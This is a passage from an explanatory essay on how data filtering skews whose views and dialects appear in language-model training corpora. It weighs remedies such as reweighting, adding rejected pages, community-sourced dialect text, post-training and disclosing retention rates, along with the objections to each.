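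Model design may also matter. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) reports that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more to repeated text. But Li, Gu and colleagues cite a study that found such models benefit from more repeats.

Two passes over B's pages are within the safe range in nearly all of this work. But if only 2 of B's pages had survived, the model would have to train on each one 120 times, and would probably memorize them instead of learning how country people write. Leaving the stratum small is also risky. Li, Gu and colleagues cite *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) for the finding that a model may never learn the facts in a source whose share of training is below a critical level, however long training lasts.

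Repeating the pages that pass the filter, like giving them more weight, cannot correct for those pages being unrepresentative. In the second bus example, most of B's surviving pages came from officials and businesses, so a developer could instead add 120 of B's rejected pages, chosen at random.

| Corpus | B's share of pages | Support for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| After filtering | 11.1% | 41.1% |
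| B's surviving pages read twice | 20% | 42.0% |
| 120 rejected B pages added | 20% | 44.1% |
| Whole crawl | 20% | 46.0% |

Adding rejected pages removes more of the error for the same amount of training. Adding the next-highest-scoring pages would probably help less, because they would tend to resemble the officials' pages.

Sedova and colleagues provide separate evidence that loosening the filter can work better than heavy repetition, even for predicting the kind of text the filter favors. They compared training on repeated passes over the top 1% of pages by DCLM's quality score with training on the top 10%, and tested how well the models predicted the quality classifier's own examples of good text. After 30 billion tokens, the model with the broader selection had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the other, so it typically gave the actual next token 1.6 times as much probability.

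### Reducing hostile portrayals

Weights can also reduce the influence of some text. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave less weight to sentences that portray a group badly. They started with 97 keywords for nationality, religion, disability and other traits. One program checked whether each word referred to people, since "blind" can describe a person or a date. Another then classified the sentence's portrayal of the group as positive, neutral or negative. Both programs were trained on labels from Mixtral, a language model.

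In sentences from more than 3 million Common Crawl pages, the program labeled over 20% of mentions of white people as negative, the highest rate of any racial or ethnic group. Udagawa and colleagues then removed negative sentences until they made up at most 1% of each group's mentions. For a group that starts at 20%, this means removing about 96% of them. The chance of finding "supremacist" in a sentence about white people fell by 81%, and the chance of finding "terrorist" in a sentence about Arab people fell by 54%. Favorable words such as "generosity" became slightly more common.

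The method keeps some sentences that a word blocklist would remove, such as one stating that not every white person is racist. But it also removes true reports. For example, it would count a sentence describing an assault by three white men who made racist comments as negative. The words most typical of negative sentences about Black people include "fatally", "cops", "shot" and "breathe", which suggests that many of these sentences report police killings. Removing them would leave out something many Black Americans write about and want others to know. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a model on the balanced text, so the effect on a model's answers is unknown.

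### New text from speakers and communities

When neither the corpus nor the pages the filter rejected contain enough of a group's writing, a developer needs new text. *Wiktionary as a Crowdsourced Lexicon for English Dialects* (2026) proposes the free online dictionary, written by volunteers, as an ethically acquired source of dialect words. But a dictionary records vocabulary and contains few of its contributors' opinions. Yang recommends collecting matched texts from native speakers and having communities check them, instead of generating dialect by rule.

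Agreements with communities would let people decide whether and how developers use their language, but small communities may struggle to supply and check enough text. Li and de Wynter (2026) studied this problem in *The Hrunting of AI*, which covers four English dialects and West Frisian, a language closely related to English. They adapted 1,000 requests to each variety and had language models answer in that variety. Three native speakers per variety judged whether each answer was accurate, grammatical and in the right variety. The researchers then tested whether Qwen3 8B, a small model, could make the same judgments, before and after fine-tuning on the speakers' labels.

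Their measure of agreement, Gwet's AC1, works much like kappa.

| Variety | Agreement among speakers | Good answers from Claude Opus 4.1 | Qwen's agreement with speakers | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 0.98 | 96.4% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Yorkshire English | 0.96 | 97.6% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Geordie, from around Newcastle | 0.67 | 71.0% | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| West Frisian | 0.61 | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
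| Cornish English | 0.51 | 58.3% | 0.15 | 0.40 |

Where speakers agreed less with one another, the model also agreed less with their majority view. Fine-tuning improved the model's performance on Cornish English, but it remained far worse than on Yorkshire English. Some answers meant to be in Cornish English were in Cornish, a Celtic language.

Li and de Wynter give two reasons why such dialects are hard to improve. Dialects with few speakers have little text and few possible annotators, who may not share a standard for spelling or grammar. The differences from standard English are also subtle, whereas a separate language such as West Frisian has more distinctive patterns for a model to learn. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence comes from only five varieties, three annotators for each and a test set of 203 answers. The instructions also required correct grammar, which is hard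 to judge in a dialect without an agreed standard.

AI-written text might make up for the shortage of human text, but it worked best on dialects that models already handled well. Training on AI-written examples improved Qwen's judgments of Yorkshire English but lowered its accuracy on Cornish English by 9.4 points. It never beat training on the speakers' own labels. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native linguists helped generate dialect conversations, partly because existing dialect text is often exaggerated.

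In the *DialectLLM* study, speakers preferred, by about 81% to 4%, replies that did not copy a user's dialect grammar. A developer might therefore add dialect text so that a model understands people who use dialect, and use post-training to keep its replies in standard English.

### Correction after pretraining

Post-training costs much less than pretraining and needs less text, and developers can repeat it when they find a problem. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that developers can repeat a small set of texts up to 64 times in fine-tuning before the model overfits. Fine-tuning can make a model forget earlier material, but mixing in general text, or introducing the new text before pretraining ends, reduces this forgetting.

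Post-training works best when the model already has the knowledge it needs. Liu and colleagues worked with American political opinions, which are common online, and balanced models' answers between Democrats and Republicans by fine-tuning on the questions that divided them. Li and de Wynter used preference training (DPO) to teach Qwen to judge Cornish English, which is uncommon online, and accuracy fell by 17.3 points. They attribute the drop to DPO's weakness at adding new knowledge.

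Prompting requires even fewer resources and has similar limits. *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect* (2026) tested models on dialect words from Mainz, Germany, and found that adding examples or rules to the prompt brought only modest gains. Prompts that ask for a group's opinions can also produce exaggerated answers, as Anthropic's model did when answering as a Russian. Users must also know that a view is missing before they can ask for it.

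Further pretraining is a middle option between pretraining from scratch and fine-tuning. *DiaLLM* (2026) continued training models on several varieties of English, and the models became better at understanding the varieties than at writing them. For opinions, the evidence suggests that, roughly, pretraining has to supply the views and the language in which people express them, while post-training can change which views a model gives by default.

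### Publishing retention rates

A developer who does not correct a skew can still report it. *SomaliWeb v1* gives the share of pages its filter removed from each source, and WebOrganizer's labels would let developers publish the same figures by topic and format. Ceron and colleagues argue that policy should require developers to be open about their training data, because the political content of that data is closely linked to models' answers.

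For the bus example, the table would list 12% for city people and 6% for country people. Those figures would be the same whether country people's surviving pages were typical or came mostly from officials. A useful report would therefore also include the stances expressed in a random sample of kept and rejected pages from each group.

### Which population the corpus should match

Every correction needs a target. In this example, 40% of city people and 70% of country people support the bus plan, and support in the filtered corpus is 43.3%.

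| Target | Country people's share | Support in the target | Error in the filtered corpus | Readings of each country page needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crawl | 20% | 46% | −2.7 points | 2 |
| The country's inhabitants | 50% | 55% | −11.7 points | 8 |
| The model's users, if a tenth live in the country | 10% | 43% | +0.3 points | 0.9 |

A corpus that is badly skewed relative to one target can match another almost exactly. Ceron and colleagues therefore call a model's consistent opinions "stances" rather than "biases", since people often take a bias to be something that needs correcting.

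Matching everyone who speaks a language gives each speaker equal weight, but many people who speak English as a second language write mostly in another one. Matching internet users is more practical because more of their writing is available. But Sarig and colleagues warn that people with internet access may not represent the whole population, and the people left out may be those whose views are already hardest to find.

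A company might prefer to match its users, since they pay for the model. This target is partly circular, because if a model understands a dialect badly, fewer speakers of that dialect will use the model, and the target will then give them less weight. Models also affect people who never use them, for example when an employer uses one to screen job applications. Matching all of humanity would include those people, but most people do not write in English, and a translated corpus would contain the translators' choices as well as the original writers' views.

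Expert opinion is a different kind of target because it does not depend on how many people hold a view. It suits questions with a correct answer, such as whether a vaccine is safe, better than it suits the bus plan. Transport economists can estimate the cost per passenger, but they have no special authority on how much a city should pay so that someone in a village can reach a clinic. A developer could reasonably use experts as the standard for facts and the affected population for disputes about values, although people often disagree about whether a question is one of fact or value.

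### The case against equal balance

Some critics object that correcting the skew would make models less accurate. If half of a corpus supported the false claim that vaccines cause autism, a model trained on it would be worse, however fair the balance seemed. But a developer can balance whose writing a corpus includes without balancing its claims, and can check facts separately. Current quality filters are a poor substitute for such checks, since GPT-3's filter scored reliable and unreliable news about equally. Some accuracy would still be lost, because groups differ in their factual beliefs. A model might learn to attribute a false belief to the people who hold it, but it might also repeat the belief when the context doesn't show who is writing.

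Correcting the skew could also amplify extremist views. If an issue has three positions and 2% of the public hold one of them, giving each position an equal share of the corpus would raise that one to 33%, more than 16 times its support. This is a good argument against equal shares for every view, but proportional shares would avoid the problem by leaving the position at 2%. A developer may still want to remove incitement or abuse whatever its share, but that decision is separate from how to represent the people who live in a region or speak a dialect.

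Some authors do not want developers to use their writing at all. Weighting a small group's pages so that a model trains on them eight times makes heavier use of the included authors' work and makes the model more likely to memorize it. Weighting also lets these authors stand in for those who refused, who may have different views. Agreements with communities better address authors' objections to being included, because people can say no, but these agreements yield less text.

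Labeling also raises privacy concerns. To correct a corpus by ethnicity, religion or region, a developer must guess these traits for millions of people who never disclosed them. The *DiaLLM* study warns that someone could misuse models that recognize dialects to infer where people come from or which group they belong to. The guesses would often be wrong, as they were for most of the pages that the dialect detector labeled as African American English.

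Measuring a skew requires far fewer labels than correcting one. With 2,000 pages from rural people who had agreed to take part, a developer could estimate a retention rate of 6% to within about one percentage point. Setting a quota or repeating pages by group would require a label for every page in the stratum. A developer could reduce the labelling by using topic, format or language as strata, but the correction would be less exact.
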